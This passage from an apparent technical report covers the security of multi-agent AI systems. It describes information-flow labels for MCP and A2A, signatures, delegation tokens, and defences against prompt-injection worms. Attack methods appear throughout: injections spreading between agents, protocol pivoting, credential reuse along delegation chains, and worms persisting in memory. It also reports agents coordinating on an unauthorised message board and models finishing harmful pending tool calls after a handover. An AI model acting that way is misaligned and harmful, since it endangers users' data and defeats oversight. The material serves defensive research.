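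In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) puts enforcement in the gateway. His system, SAMOS, labels tools rather than individual results. Each tool has one label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. In a case study of the GitHub attack, reading a public issue set the session's level to low, and the gateway then blocked the agent from reading a private repository. The same rule would stop the company's triage agent from checking whether a private fix already exists.

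A single label for a whole tool also fails when the tool can read both public and private repositories, as GitHub's can. Ntousakis suggests that such a tool could return a label with each result, or that its maker could split it into two tools. The first option requires labels on data, which SAMOS was meant to avoid. SAMOS also assumes that tools are honest. One case study is little evidence of how it would perform in daily use.

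SAMOS starts a session whenever a client connects to a server. Under the July 2026 specification, a connection no longer identifies a run, so a gateway like SAMOS would need the client to send a run identifier or the context's label with every call.

GitHub's separate gateway for its Agentic Workflows also enforces rules on traffic. An administrator can limit the repositories that a source server may return and set a minimum integrity level for their content. Other servers can have a write policy. These controls suit workflows whose sources and destinations the company knows in advance.

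### Support in two clients

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for information-flow labels, which a setting called FIDES_IFC turns on. The agent keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result, and attaches it to every tool call. Built-in policies then check calls to some of the GitHub server's tools.

At the time of Microsoft's post, this support covered only some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers. It could apply to an agent that moves data between a private and a public repository, but it could not protect a run that also used a mail server. Its single context label also leads to label creep.

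Microsoft's Agent Framework gives developers more control, but they have to build their own agent with it. Its security module is experimental and, according to the documentation, available only in Python, with a .NET version to follow. The module includes the two-model pattern and hides untrusted results by default, but each query to the quarantined model is a single exchange.

The framework has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity (the strictest, for personal data and credentials). It can therefore stop an agent from posting private data publicly, but these levels can't express which colleagues may read a particular email.

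According to Microsoft, a developer can label each item that a tool returns or declare one integrity level for all of the tool's output. A declared level overrides the labels of the tool's inputs. This is reasonable for a tool that fetches web pages, which should always return untrusted data. But if a developer declares a translation tool as trusted, its translation of a stranger's issue will be labeled trusted even though the original was untrusted.

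If the developer does neither, the documentation is inconsistent about which label applies. It gives a default of untrusted, but also a rule that joins the labels of the inputs. Under that rule, a web page would count as trusted if the user had typed its address. Developers should therefore explicitly label every tool that brings in outside data.

### The work for each tool

To add a server to Microsoft's gateway, a company has to write three things for each tool. Suppose it wants to connect a bug tracker in which customers' reports sit beside staff notes:

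1. **An output schema.** This lists the fields that a search returns, such as the bug's number, its status, the customer's text and the staff notes.
2. **A labelling function.** This Python function marks the customer's text as untrusted and everything as readable only by staff. It also carries over the labels of the search terms, since they influenced the result.
3. **A policy.** This decides when the agent may use the tool. Search terms go to the tracker's server, so the policy should block a search that contains a secret which the tracker's operators may not read. The company can write the policy in Rego or choose one that comes with the gateway.

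The function must cover every copy of the data. For compatibility with older clients, MCP recommends that tools returning structured data also return it as plain text. If the planner hides the customer's text in one copy but the model receives the other, the injection still reaches the model.

Ten servers with ten tools each would need 100 schemas, 100 labelling functions and up to 100 policies, since many tools could share a policy. The company would also have to check this work whenever a server's maker changed a tool. Neither Microsoft nor Ntousakis reports how long this work takes, but Ntousakis considers manual annotation the main limitation of SAMOS, which needs much less detail per tool.

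Microsoft also suggests a shortcut that infers labels and rules from MCP's existing hints. It labels results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It treats every argument as a possible influence on the result. It always allows read-only tools that stay within a closed system, and allows read-only tools that reach outside if all the arguments are public. It asks the user before running destructive tools.

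This requires no code for individual tools, but the labels are less accurate. The table assumes that GitHub's tools are open-world, that the staff wiki is not, and that all of them require a login:

| Tool call | Guess from the hints | More accurate label or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public contribution guide | Untrusted and private | Trusted and public, if a maintainer merged it |
| Read code in the private repository | Untrusted and private | Trusted and private |
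| Read a wiki page that quotes a customer | Trusted and private | Untrusted and private |
| Post a public comment | None of Microsoft's example rules applies | Block if the context contains private data |

The guesses in the first two rows are too strict and would stop the agent from doing useful work. The wiki guess is too lenient, because a closed system can still contain text written by a stranger. The rules don't cover the comment tool. Posting a comment only adds content, so it is neither read-only nor destructive, yet private data leaked this way in the GitLost attack. The company would have to write a rule for tools that add content in public places.

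The shortcut also depends on the hints being true. Where they are missing, MCP's defaults make every tool open-world and potentially destructive, so the user would have to approve every call.

The company could use GitHub's labels unchanged for issues and private code, and add its own function for merged public code. It should write all three parts for the bug tracker, the mailbox, and any other tool that handles private data or can send data out. The guessed labels are good enough for a weather lookup, as long as the agent sends it only public data.

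## Designing messages between agents

A policy engine can treat everything a tool returns as data. A message from another agent is harder to handle because it usually contains a request, and the receiver is useful only if it sometimes does what the sender asks. When the company's triage agent asks its coding agent to fix a bug, some of the wording may still come from an issue that a stranger filed.

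The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives such messages a common format and lets each agent check who has contacted it. It leaves most other checks to the agents' developers. In August 2026 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). A2A is still far less common than MCP. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A.

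### How an A2A exchange works

The latest release is version 1.0.0. The client is the agent or application that makes a request, and the remote agent carries it out. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the two work together without access to each other's reasoning, memory or tools. An exchange goes like this:

1. The client downloads the remote agent's card from a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version and skills, and the addresses and formats it accepts. Login methods and signatures are optional.
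2. The client logs in with one of the methods on the card, such as an OAuth token, an API key or a certificate. The credentials travel with the connection, outside the message.
3. The client sends a message made of parts, which can be text, files or structured data.
4. The remote agent either replies with a message or opens a task. It can pause the task to ask for more input or another authorisation. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
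5. The remote agent returns any finished work, such as a document or an image, as an artifact.

Each message has the role "user" or "agent". The client's messages have the role "user" even when the client is an agent. If the coding agent's harness copies that role into its model's prompt, a stranger's words get the same priority as a request from the agent's own user. Peters-Gill and colleagues' three CaMeL agents failed in a similar way. The harness should use the role only to identify which end of the connection sent the message.

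A client reads an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, warns that someone who tampers with a card can redirect calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. A signature lets the client detect such changes. The signing software puts the card's fields in a fixed order, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and signs the result. The client then checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Signing and checking are each optional.

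The client also needs a reliable way to get the key. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a check that fetches the key from an address given in the signature. An attacker who replaces the whole card could also replace that address and sign the new card with their own key. The client should therefore accept keys only from publishers it already trusts. The Linux Foundation has taken on Agent Name Service, a project to give agents identities that others can verify.

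### Where a message could carry labels

A2A has no field for a label or for provenance (the record of where the content came from). Docs.rs' *Struct Message*, the documentation for a Rust version of the protocol, marks only the message ID, the role and the parts as compulsory. Several fields could still be useful:

| Field | Contents | Possible use | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message ID | A unique ID from the sender | Lets a provenance record refer to this message | Yes |
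| Reference task IDs | Related tasks | Shows which earlier work the message draws on | No |
| Metadata | Any named values | Holds the label and the list of sources | No |
| Extensions | The additions to A2A that the message uses | Tells the receiver's software how to read the metadata | No |

An extension is a published addition to the protocol. The client lists the extensions it wants in the A2A-Extensions request header, as pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026) documents. Two companies could agree on a label format without waiting for a new version of A2A, but an agent can comply fully with A2A without reading the labels.

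The data company Eon moved three specialised agents out of its assistant and connected them through A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. Eon's engineers would choose A2A again.

The label also has to reach the policy engine. Writing it in the text leaves the decision to the model, and Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, measured how differently models respond. Each model received a fictional customer record through MCP and could either message a remote agent over A2A or stop. The record contained the same personal details every time, but its first line marked it as confidential, marked it as public, or was missing. A trial counted as a leak if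 the message contained any of six details word for word:

| Model | Leaks with "confidential" | Leaks with no label | Leaks with "public" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The models leaked so little without a label that the test can't show whether marking a record "confidential" helps. It ran only ten records, four times each per label, so the exact rates matter less than the spread between models. Sharing a record marked public is not a mistake if the label is right, but if an attacker can add that label to a private record, whether the record leaks depends on which model reads it. A policy engine that takes the label from protected metadata would apply the same rule to all four models.

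### What a signature proves

Suppose the coding agent receives a signed request from the triage agent to fix a crash and add a new package to the build. Its software should check four properties separately:

| Property | What can establish it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message | A login or a signature | Whether an attacker is steering the sender |
| Whether anyone altered it | A signature over the whole message | Whether the original text was safe |
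| What the sender may ask for | A permission for this job | Whether the job is a good idea |
| Whether its content can be trusted | A record of who influenced it, and a rule for using it | Whether the record is complete |

A valid signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. If an injection has taken over the triage agent's model, the agent's software will still sign the hostile request, and the coding agent will correctly find the signature valid. Cryptographers call the second property integrity, but it is different from what integrity labels track. A message can arrive unaltered and still be untrusted because a stranger supplied the words.

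A2A's signatures cover the agent card but not the messages. The encrypted connection protects each message only between neighbouring agents, so if a third agent relays the request, the coding agent can check the relay's identity but not whether the relay changed the text. To detect such changes, the company would need an extension that signs each message.

Signatures are more useful when they also cover provenance. The triage agent's harness could attach a list of everything in the model's context, with each item's label, and sign the list together with the message. The harness has to write the list because a hijacked model might leave out the stranger's issue. Each later agent would add and sign its own entry. An injection could still change the request, but the list would show that the model had read the issue.

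The protection ends if the attacker gains control of the harness or the signing key, because they can then put a valid signature on a false list. An agent with a shell might be able to read a key stored on the same machine, so the company should keep the key in a separate service that signs only what the harness submits.

The receiver should also ignore any claim of authority in the text itself, such as "the security team has approved this". Mahapatra tested models with messages from a remote agent claiming that an action already had approval. No model requested the forbidden action in 319 trials, but none did so after honest messages either, so this is weak evidence that the models resist false claims. The false claims did make Claude Sonnet 5 stop less often, in 25% of trials rather than 95%, and it often ran a harmless diagnostic tool instead.

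### Asking the coding agent for a fix

The simplest request for a fix is a paragraph of English. This is convenient because the triage agent can include every detail from the issue, but those details may include an injection. The company has already forbidden free text from issues to reach the coding agent. A typed request replaces the paragraph with fields whose permitted values the company sets in advance:

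```
action:     fix_bug
component:  parser
symptom:    crash
version:    4.1
issue:      212
```

The coding agent's software rejects any request with an unknown value or an extra field. It turns the values in accepted requests into a fixed instruction for the model, so the triage agent writes none of the prompt. The small number of options leaves little room for an attacker's message, as with a quarantined model's restricted answers.

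A hijacked triage agent can still choose any combination the request permits, so the company should include an action only if it would let a stranger trigger it. The company could include "fix a bug" if the result is a draft that a maintainer reviews, but not "release a new version". The request has no field for adding a package, so the triage agent can't ask for that.

The issue number needs special care because it points to the stranger's text. If the coding agent looks up issue 212, the injection still reaches its model. Such pointers also helped AgentWorm spread. The company should use the number only to link the finished pull request to the issue, and block the coding agent from opening the issue.

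These five fields may not be enough to find the bug. Ordinary software could run the file attached to the issue in a sandbox and add the name of the function that crashed, chosen from a list of functions in the company's code. For bugs that don't cause a crash, a maintainer could read the issue and write a short description, but that takes staff time, and a careless maintainer could copy the injection into the description. Typed requests therefore suit common, well-understood jobs better than unusual ones.

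The company also has to decide whose permissions the coding agent uses. If the triage agent passes on its own access token, the coding agent can then comment on every issue, and anyone who steals the token can search the private repository. If the coding agent uses only its own permissions, a hijacked triage agent can trick it into misusing them, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

A permission issued for just one job avoids both problems. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) recommends OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard for swapping one access token for another. The triage agent would exchange its token at the company's authorisation server for a new one that names both the triage agent and the person who started the work. For this job, the new token might allow one branch and one draft pull request in the public repository and expire after two hours. The policy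 engine would allow a call only if both the new token and the coding agent's own permissions cover it.

If an engineer started the work, the token should name the engineer. If a public issue started it automatically, the authorisation server should grant fewer permissions because no employee requested the work. Leaving the private repository out of the token's scope also prevents a hostile request from causing its code to be copied into a public pull request, unless the code is already in the coding agent's context or on its disk. A hijacked triage agent can still obtain a valid token for a harmful job, but the token limits what the job can do.

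The request also needs a label, and the receiver may make that label stricter but never looser. The coding agent's software can enforce this by joining the sender's label with its own label for the channel:

label used = sender's label ⊔ receiver's label for the channel

Suppose the triage agent mistakenly marks a request as trusted. The company's map shows that strangers can influence this channel, so the coding agent's software labels the channel untrusted, and the join of the two labels is untrusted. Similarly, if the sender marks the request as readable only by staff, it remains staff-only even though the receiver normally treats the channel as public. Only an endorsement or declassification can loosen these restrictions.

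The trusted-action rule would block even a correctly typed request, because its values still come from a stranger's issue. The company needs a narrow endorsement that lets an untrusted request start a draft pull request if every field passes the format check. The company should not declassify requests automatically. If the triage agent has already searched the private repository, its request is restricted to staff, and the coding agent can't use it to write a public pull request. The triage agent should therefore send the request before it searches, or do the search in a separate session.

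### Longer chains of agents

Permissions are harder to track when the receiving agent passes the work to another agent. A2A identifies only the agent at the other end of each connection, so the original requester's identity is lost after one hop. *AgentRFC* (2026) adds that A2A doesn't specify the scope of delegation, when to obtain consent, what to record or how to revoke credentials.

Lotfi and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose an engineer gives a job to the triage agent, which passes it to a contractor's agent, which passes part of it to a package registry's agent. The registry's agent pauses the task and asks for credentials. The request travels back along the chain and appears to the engineer to come from the triage agent. If the engineer's credentials then pass through the contractor's agent, that agent can keep and reuse them.

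Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that records the requester and every agent in the chain, so the engineer can see who wants the credentials. They also propose that the credentials work only at the intended service and only for the intended agent, which would prove its identity with its own private key. A copy would then be useless to the contractor's agent. Because every agent in the chain has to support this scheme, they want it in the protocol.

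They found another gap in contexts, which group related messages into one conversation. Google Cloud's *Message* explains that the remote agent assigns each context an ID, which the client can include in later messages. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. A client that learns another client's context ID could therefore send a message into that conversation, receive a reply based on its history, and influence later replies. The coding agent's software should record which client owns each context and reject messages from others. It should also keep the context's label from one task to the next.

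Lotfi and colleagues found these problems by modeling the specification as 37 states and 76 transitions, then searching the model for attacks that break no rule. They assumed that every agent followed the specification and used all its optional protections. A language model proposed and checked the attacks, and people then confirmed 11 of 15 distinct findings. The analysis shows what the protocol permits, but the researchers did not attack any running products. A careful company may already have added the missing checks. A2A's steering committee is working with the researchers on changes.

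### Labels between companies

Within one company, "staff" means a specific group of people and "trusted" refers to a specific set of rules, but neither label has a clear meaning elsewhere. Suppose the company's parser uses a supplier's library, and the supplier's agent accepts bug reports over A2A. The company's triage agent sends it a crash log labelled "trusted, staff". The supplier's policy engine may apply "staff" to the supplier's own employees, and "trusted" may allow the supplier's agent to run commands from the log, although the company meant only that its own software had produced the log. Replacing "staff" with a list of user IDs would not help, because the supplier's directory doesn't contain them.

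Once the log has left, the company can't enforce its label, and A2A gives it no view of what the supplier's agent does. The policy engine should therefore treat the message as a release to the whole supplier, and allow it only if the supplier is on the reader list. For labels to mean anything after that, the two companies have to agree on:

1. Full names for groups, such as "security team at the supplier", that both policy engines match to the same people.
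2. Integrity labels that describe origin, such as "written by an employee" or "contains text from the public", so that each company can apply its own rules about trust.
3. The strictest treatment for any label that the receiver's software doesn't recognise.
4. Who may declassify or endorse data, and for which uses.
5. Whether the receiver may pass on copies and anything derived from them, when it must delete them, and which logs it must provide.

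An A2A extension could define the names, labels and defaults, and the company's software could refuse to send private data to any agent whose card doesn't list that extension. The duties about copying and deleting data need a contract, because no message format can show what a supplier does with data on its own machines.

Agreeing on what terms mean is easier when the task is narrow. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed records called mandates. As DZone explains, one mandate records what the user authorised, another records what the agent is buying, and a third carries details of the transaction to the payment network. Companies already agree fairly well on what "price" and "buyer" mean, but not on what "trusted" means. AP2 extends MCP and A2A, so weaknesses in those protocols can affect it.

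A company also has little evidence that another company's agent has the skills listed on its card. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a signature shows who published the card but not whether those skills are real. A dishonest agent could claim expertise in tax law, receive a client's accounts and return invented advice without breaking any A2A rule. They suggest that clients require a signed statement from an independent assessor before sending sensitive work. That statement would not cover the agent's later behavior, so the label on the agent's answers should still reflect how much the company trusts the supplier.

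### Protocol pivoting

An attack can also enter through one protocol and act through another. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) calls this protocol pivoting. It outlines an attack in which an injected instruction leads an agent to call an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent interacts with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

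In the company's case, an injection could reach the triage agent through GitHub's MCP server and then the coding agent through an A2A request. GitHub's server would check the triage agent's token, and the coding agent would check the triage agent's login. Both checks would succeed because the attacker doesn't need to fake an identity.

GitHub's server can mark the issue as untrusted in the metadata of its MCP result, but nothing in A2A copies that mark into the next message. To keep a record of the stranger's influence, the triage agent's harness has to copy the mark, and the coding agent's harness has to join it to its own context's label before the model reads the request. If the coding agent then calls an MCP tool, its harness should send the same label with the call. The policy engine can then apply one rule to the whole path, whichever protocols it crosses.

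Syed's document is an individual Internet-Draft, which is a working paper and not a standard, and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. It describes the pattern but doesn't measure how often the pattern succeeds. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, connects the pattern with a real flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox. Before Google fixed the flaw, an attacker could use a redirect to make the server contact internal addresses. The flaw shows what a pivoting attack might reach, though it didn't involve one agent passing instructions to another. Antipov recommends treating other agents' messages as untrusted input and authorising sensitive actions separately.

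### Four defences on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026), Paul and Nandy tested several such defences together on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of attack. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

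They then added four defences:

- Agents signed their messages and attached a record of earlier contributors, and receivers set aside unsigned messages.
- Software at each agent's boundary checked the format and length of messages and looked for instructions.
- Each agent could use only the tools for its role.
- A monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

With only warnings in the system prompts, 31.2% of attacks succeeded. With all four defences, the figure was 4.2%. The results varied with the attacker's route:

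| Route of attack | Warnings only | Signing | Boundary checks | Tool limits | Monitor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The last column averages about 3.2% across the 14 attacks, not 4.2%. Boundary checks made no difference to messages between agents, even though the researchers placed them at every agent's boundary and designed one to stop overlong messages, which were one of the attacks.

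The result for signing is the most doubtful. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but one of the attacks that signing supposedly prevents comes from a compromised agent, which would sign its messages correctly. They also credit signing with preventing only three of the four attacks through messages. The fourth succeeded 28% of the time without defences, so if signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the average success rate would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%. The test may have inserted some attacks as unsigned messages, which would show that signing stops impostors but not that it stops compromised agents. The provenance record might help against compromised agents, but only with a rule that restricts messages influenced by outsiders, and they describe no such rule.

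Even without these problems, tests on one system can show little about others. Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and took the highest success rate among them for each attack. They refined the attacks against the warnings in the prompts but not against the four defences, so an attacker who knew the defences might do much better. They acknowledge this and cite a review in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

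They also don't report how many legitimate jobs the defended system finished. The defences added only 225 milliseconds to a run with 15 messages, but the check for instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If those errors were independent and each message went through one check, about 30% of harmless 15-message runs would have at least one flagged message.

Other multi-agent systems give quite different results. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested two medical systems without defences, using the same model and 100 questions. Injections succeeded 53.7% of the time in one and 44.9% in the other. PromptArmor, the best existing defence in the paper's main test, still let 10–24% of attacks succeed there, depending on the system. On two other benchmarks, the existing defences helped little. The 4.2% rate is therefore a poor guide to what the company should expect from its own agents.

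The tool limits are easier to apply elsewhere because they don't depend on recognising an attack. In Paul and Nandy's test, the limits blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but they didn't block attacks that misused permitted tools. If the company's triage agent has no tool for publishing packages, no message can make it publish one directly. The triage agent can still ask an agent that has the tool, so the receiving agent has to check the request as well.

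## Containing an agent that has already been compromised

Some harmful requests will also get past the receiving agent's checks. A designer should therefore assume that one agent already follows an attacker's instructions and work out how many others that agent could affect before anyone notices.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. The simplest version for agents is:

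reproduction number = agents reached × chance that each one passes the harm on

Suppose a compromised agent has a 3% chance of compromising each agent it reaches. This is close to the share of indirect injections that still worked on GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's October tests, but the figure is only illustrative because those tests measured whether the model obeyed the attack, not whether it repeated it. A compromised agent that reaches 40 others will compromise 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 of them on average. Each of those compromises another 1.2, so the outbreak can keep growing. If each agent reaches only 20 others, the average falls to 0.6, and an outbreak ends after affecting 2.5 agents on average, including the first.

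Individual outbreaks vary a lot around these averages. At an average of 1.2, about two in three still die out early by chance. At 0.6, an outbreak rarely goes far, but it may still reach the agent that can publish the company's software.

Broadcast channels can cancel the benefit of a more resistant model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, points out that a tenfold drop in the chance of compromising each reader gains nothing if the channel reaches ten times as many agents. In a forum where every agent reads every post, a compromised agent will on average compromise more than one other once there are more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model the study compared. If the chance were 3% per reader, the forum would pass that threshold with its 35th member.

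The formula assumes that agents fail independently, that the chance of compromise is fixed, and that each agent meets the harmful message only once. If all the agents run the same model, a message that fools one will probably fool the rest. An average success rate of 3% could then mean that three attacks in 100 work on every agent and the rest work on none. For one of those three attacks, an agent with 20 recipients would have a reproduction number of 20, not the 0.6 that the formula gives.

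The AgentWorm trials showed that the chance also varies with the model and the route. Repeated exposure also raises the chance. An agent that receives ten messages, each with an independent 3% chance of success, has a 26% chance of failing at least once. With 20 recipients, this raises the reproduction number from 0.6 to about 5.3.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how many others each infected assistant went on to infect, in simulations of 30 personal assistants running on OpenClaw. Each assistant had a private memory and could not message the others. Their users exchanged files, and the researchers planted an attack in three of them. An infected assistant kept the attacker's goal in its memory and wrote it into later files. Assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The attack reached 60–80%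 of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

Individual assistants varied widely around these averages. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. A designer with little time should start with the agents whose files have the most readers.

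### Mutation and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) adds two processes to this model. The first is mutation, in which an agent starts to misbehave during ordinary work, without any harmful message or change to the model itself. If each decision had a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, 10,000 independent decisions would produce at least one case 63% of the time. The paper was partly motivated by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. An independent investigation cited in the paper counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files.

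The second process is recovery, which includes an agent correcting itself and an operator isolating or resetting it. If all the agents are alike, the reproduction number becomes:

R₀ = (λ / γ) × q

Here λ is the rate at which a compromised agent contacts others, γ is the rate at which compromised agents recover, and q is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the harmful behaviour. An agent stays compromised for 1/γ on average. If it contacts ten others an hour for four hours, it reaches 40 agents, and when q is 3%, an average of 1.2 of them adopt the behaviour, as before. Resetting it after two hours lowers that average to 0.6, so halving the response time helps as much as halving the number of recipients. A reset agent is not immune and can adopt the same behaviour again.

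Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt harmful behaviour, though they did not measure R₀. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent took over another agent's unfinished job, with a history that ended in a pending harmful tool call. The only new instruction was "Continue". Four models did harm in 40–95% of these scenarios, compared with 0–5% on ordinary tasks. Their rates of harm were also 5 to 45 percentage points higher after the handover than when they were directly asked to take the same harmful action.

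The pending tool call strongly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm when given only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the history, although in those runs it stalled or left the job unresolved instead of finishing it safely. With the whole history, including the pending call, it did harm 85% of the time. Software that hands over work should therefore drop any pending call and let the new agent propose its own, which the policy engine can check. The tests covered a single handover with one attempt per scenario, so they don't show how far such behaviour would spread.

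Zhang and colleagues' projections for AgentWorm assumed that each agent had five peers and that operators cleaned 5% of infected agents each round. Under those assumptions, the worm spread 21 to 32 times as fast as operators removed it. They also plotted a case in which operators clean half of the infected agents each round. Their formula then has the worm spreading 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast as it is removed, which would leave 37–58% of agents infected indefinitely. Operators would have to clean 67–81% per round to eliminate the worm. The laboratory infection rates were probably too high, but cleaning alone looks like a poor plan if the number of contacts stays the same.

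### Fewer connections and limits on sending

A harmful instruction spreads only if an agent reads it, stores it, reads it again later, acts on it and sends it to another agent, where the cycle repeats. Removing the connection between two agents stops one from sending it to the other. For example, the company's triage agent needs to reach the coding agent, but not the agents that handle invoices or staff records.

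Agents may be connected in ways that a system diagram doesn't show. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for testing agents, in which each run should be separate. With the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two containers shared a network, and one could read a file that the other served. Switching off the network closed this path. A company can run the same check by having one agent write a new random marker and trying to read it from another agent's environment, both while the first agent is running and in a later run.

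The layout of connections between agents matters as well as their number. In the Mind Viruses experiments, few agents adopted an idea when it had to pass through a single intermediary. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of several layouts with six models on three benchmarks of harmful requests. The layout that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests rather than spread, but the result is a good reason to test a layout before relying on it.

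A limit on sending also interrupts the sending step by lowering λ. If the triage agent normally requests three fixes a day, a cap of five would rarely delay real work but would stop a hijacked agent from sending hundreds. The cap should cover the number of different recipients as well as messages.

Such limits don't work well for shared files, because a file counts as one message however many agents read it. In one run reported in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. The researchers suggest screening the most widely shared files first.

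The paper also recommends a list of approved outside servers. In its main attack, infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's server, which returned it with a fresh copy of the attack. Blocking that server would force the assistants to reproduce the attack from memory, which they do less accurately.

### Protecting start-up files and memory

An agent that can't change the files it loads at startup can't store an attack in them. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) show why a company needs to restrict file writes and messaging separately. They built a worm that spread across three open-source agent frameworks without any human action after the first message. In one framework, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it in the agent's files, while turning off file writes stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Only turning off both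 stopped it completely, and the agent could then do little ordinary work.

Their defence, RTW-A, instead controls re-entry, the moment when stored text returns to the model's context. It has a different rule for each kind of text:

- **Start-up files.** The agent can't change them while it runs. An administrator updates them through a separate, signed process. This interrupts storage.
- **Long-term memory.** The agent's notes go into a holding area that the harness never loads automatically. Software promotes a note to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, and stays within limits on its authority and lifetime. A preferred date format could pass, but an instruction to forward future build logs could not. This also interrupts storage.
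- **Ordinary files.** The agent may write them after reading outside text, but the software marks them as tainted. It won't load a tainted file into the model's context while the agent can still take high-risk actions. Other programs may check or compile the file if they return only limited results, such as an error code. This interrupts the second reading.
- **Web pages, emails and messages.** The agent may read them, but it then loses high-risk actions such as sending messages, running commands and changing trusted memory. It gets them back after a context reset or an approved check outside the model. This interrupts action and sending.

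The last rule is close to Biba's low-water mark policy, but in RTW-A a restricted extract is one way to clear the taint, so the triage agent could still send its typed request for a fix.

Zha and Wang proved that under these rules no attacker's text can enter storage, return to a model's context and then cause a high-risk action. The proof requires the software to control every relevant read and action, and to start from a clean state. Labels must survive restarts and file renames, and the model must not be able to remove them. The proof also assumes that the software refuses high-risk actions after an untrusted read, but the design lets a person approve them, so an approved message could still carry the worm to the next agent.

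In tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They report no disruption to ordinary work, but give no completion rates and are withholding the speed measurements until the affected frameworks have fixes. The proof is therefore better evidence for the design than the tests are. RTW-A would miss a mutation, as Wu and colleagues define it, or the cheating in Vaid's experiments, because neither starts with text that the software would mark as untrusted.

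### Labels that last from one request to the next

RTW-A restricts what an agent may load from storage. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) lets an agent reuse stored results while keeping their contents away from the planning model. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The hidden instruction could change the agent's plan, and the account number could misdirect the money even if the plan is correct.

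SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its confidentiality and integrity labels, and a description. The planning model sees only the description, which an earlier planning step wrote without seeing the value. As in CaMeL, the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. Software then checks the plan against the stored labels and retrieves the value only while the plan is running. If the value is an invoice containing a hidden instruction, the instruction can't influence the plan, and the invoice's untrusted account number can't go into a payment tool that requires trusted input. The same rule also blocks payment when the invoice is genuine.

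Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into series of two to five requests and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano:

| What the planning model sees of stored results | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and descriptions | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the values did little to stop the agent from finding what it needed. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, the agent retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them. With the checks on, about 45% of runs ended because a plan broke a rule. On the original single-request tasks, the checks lowered completion from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks from 0.4% to zero.

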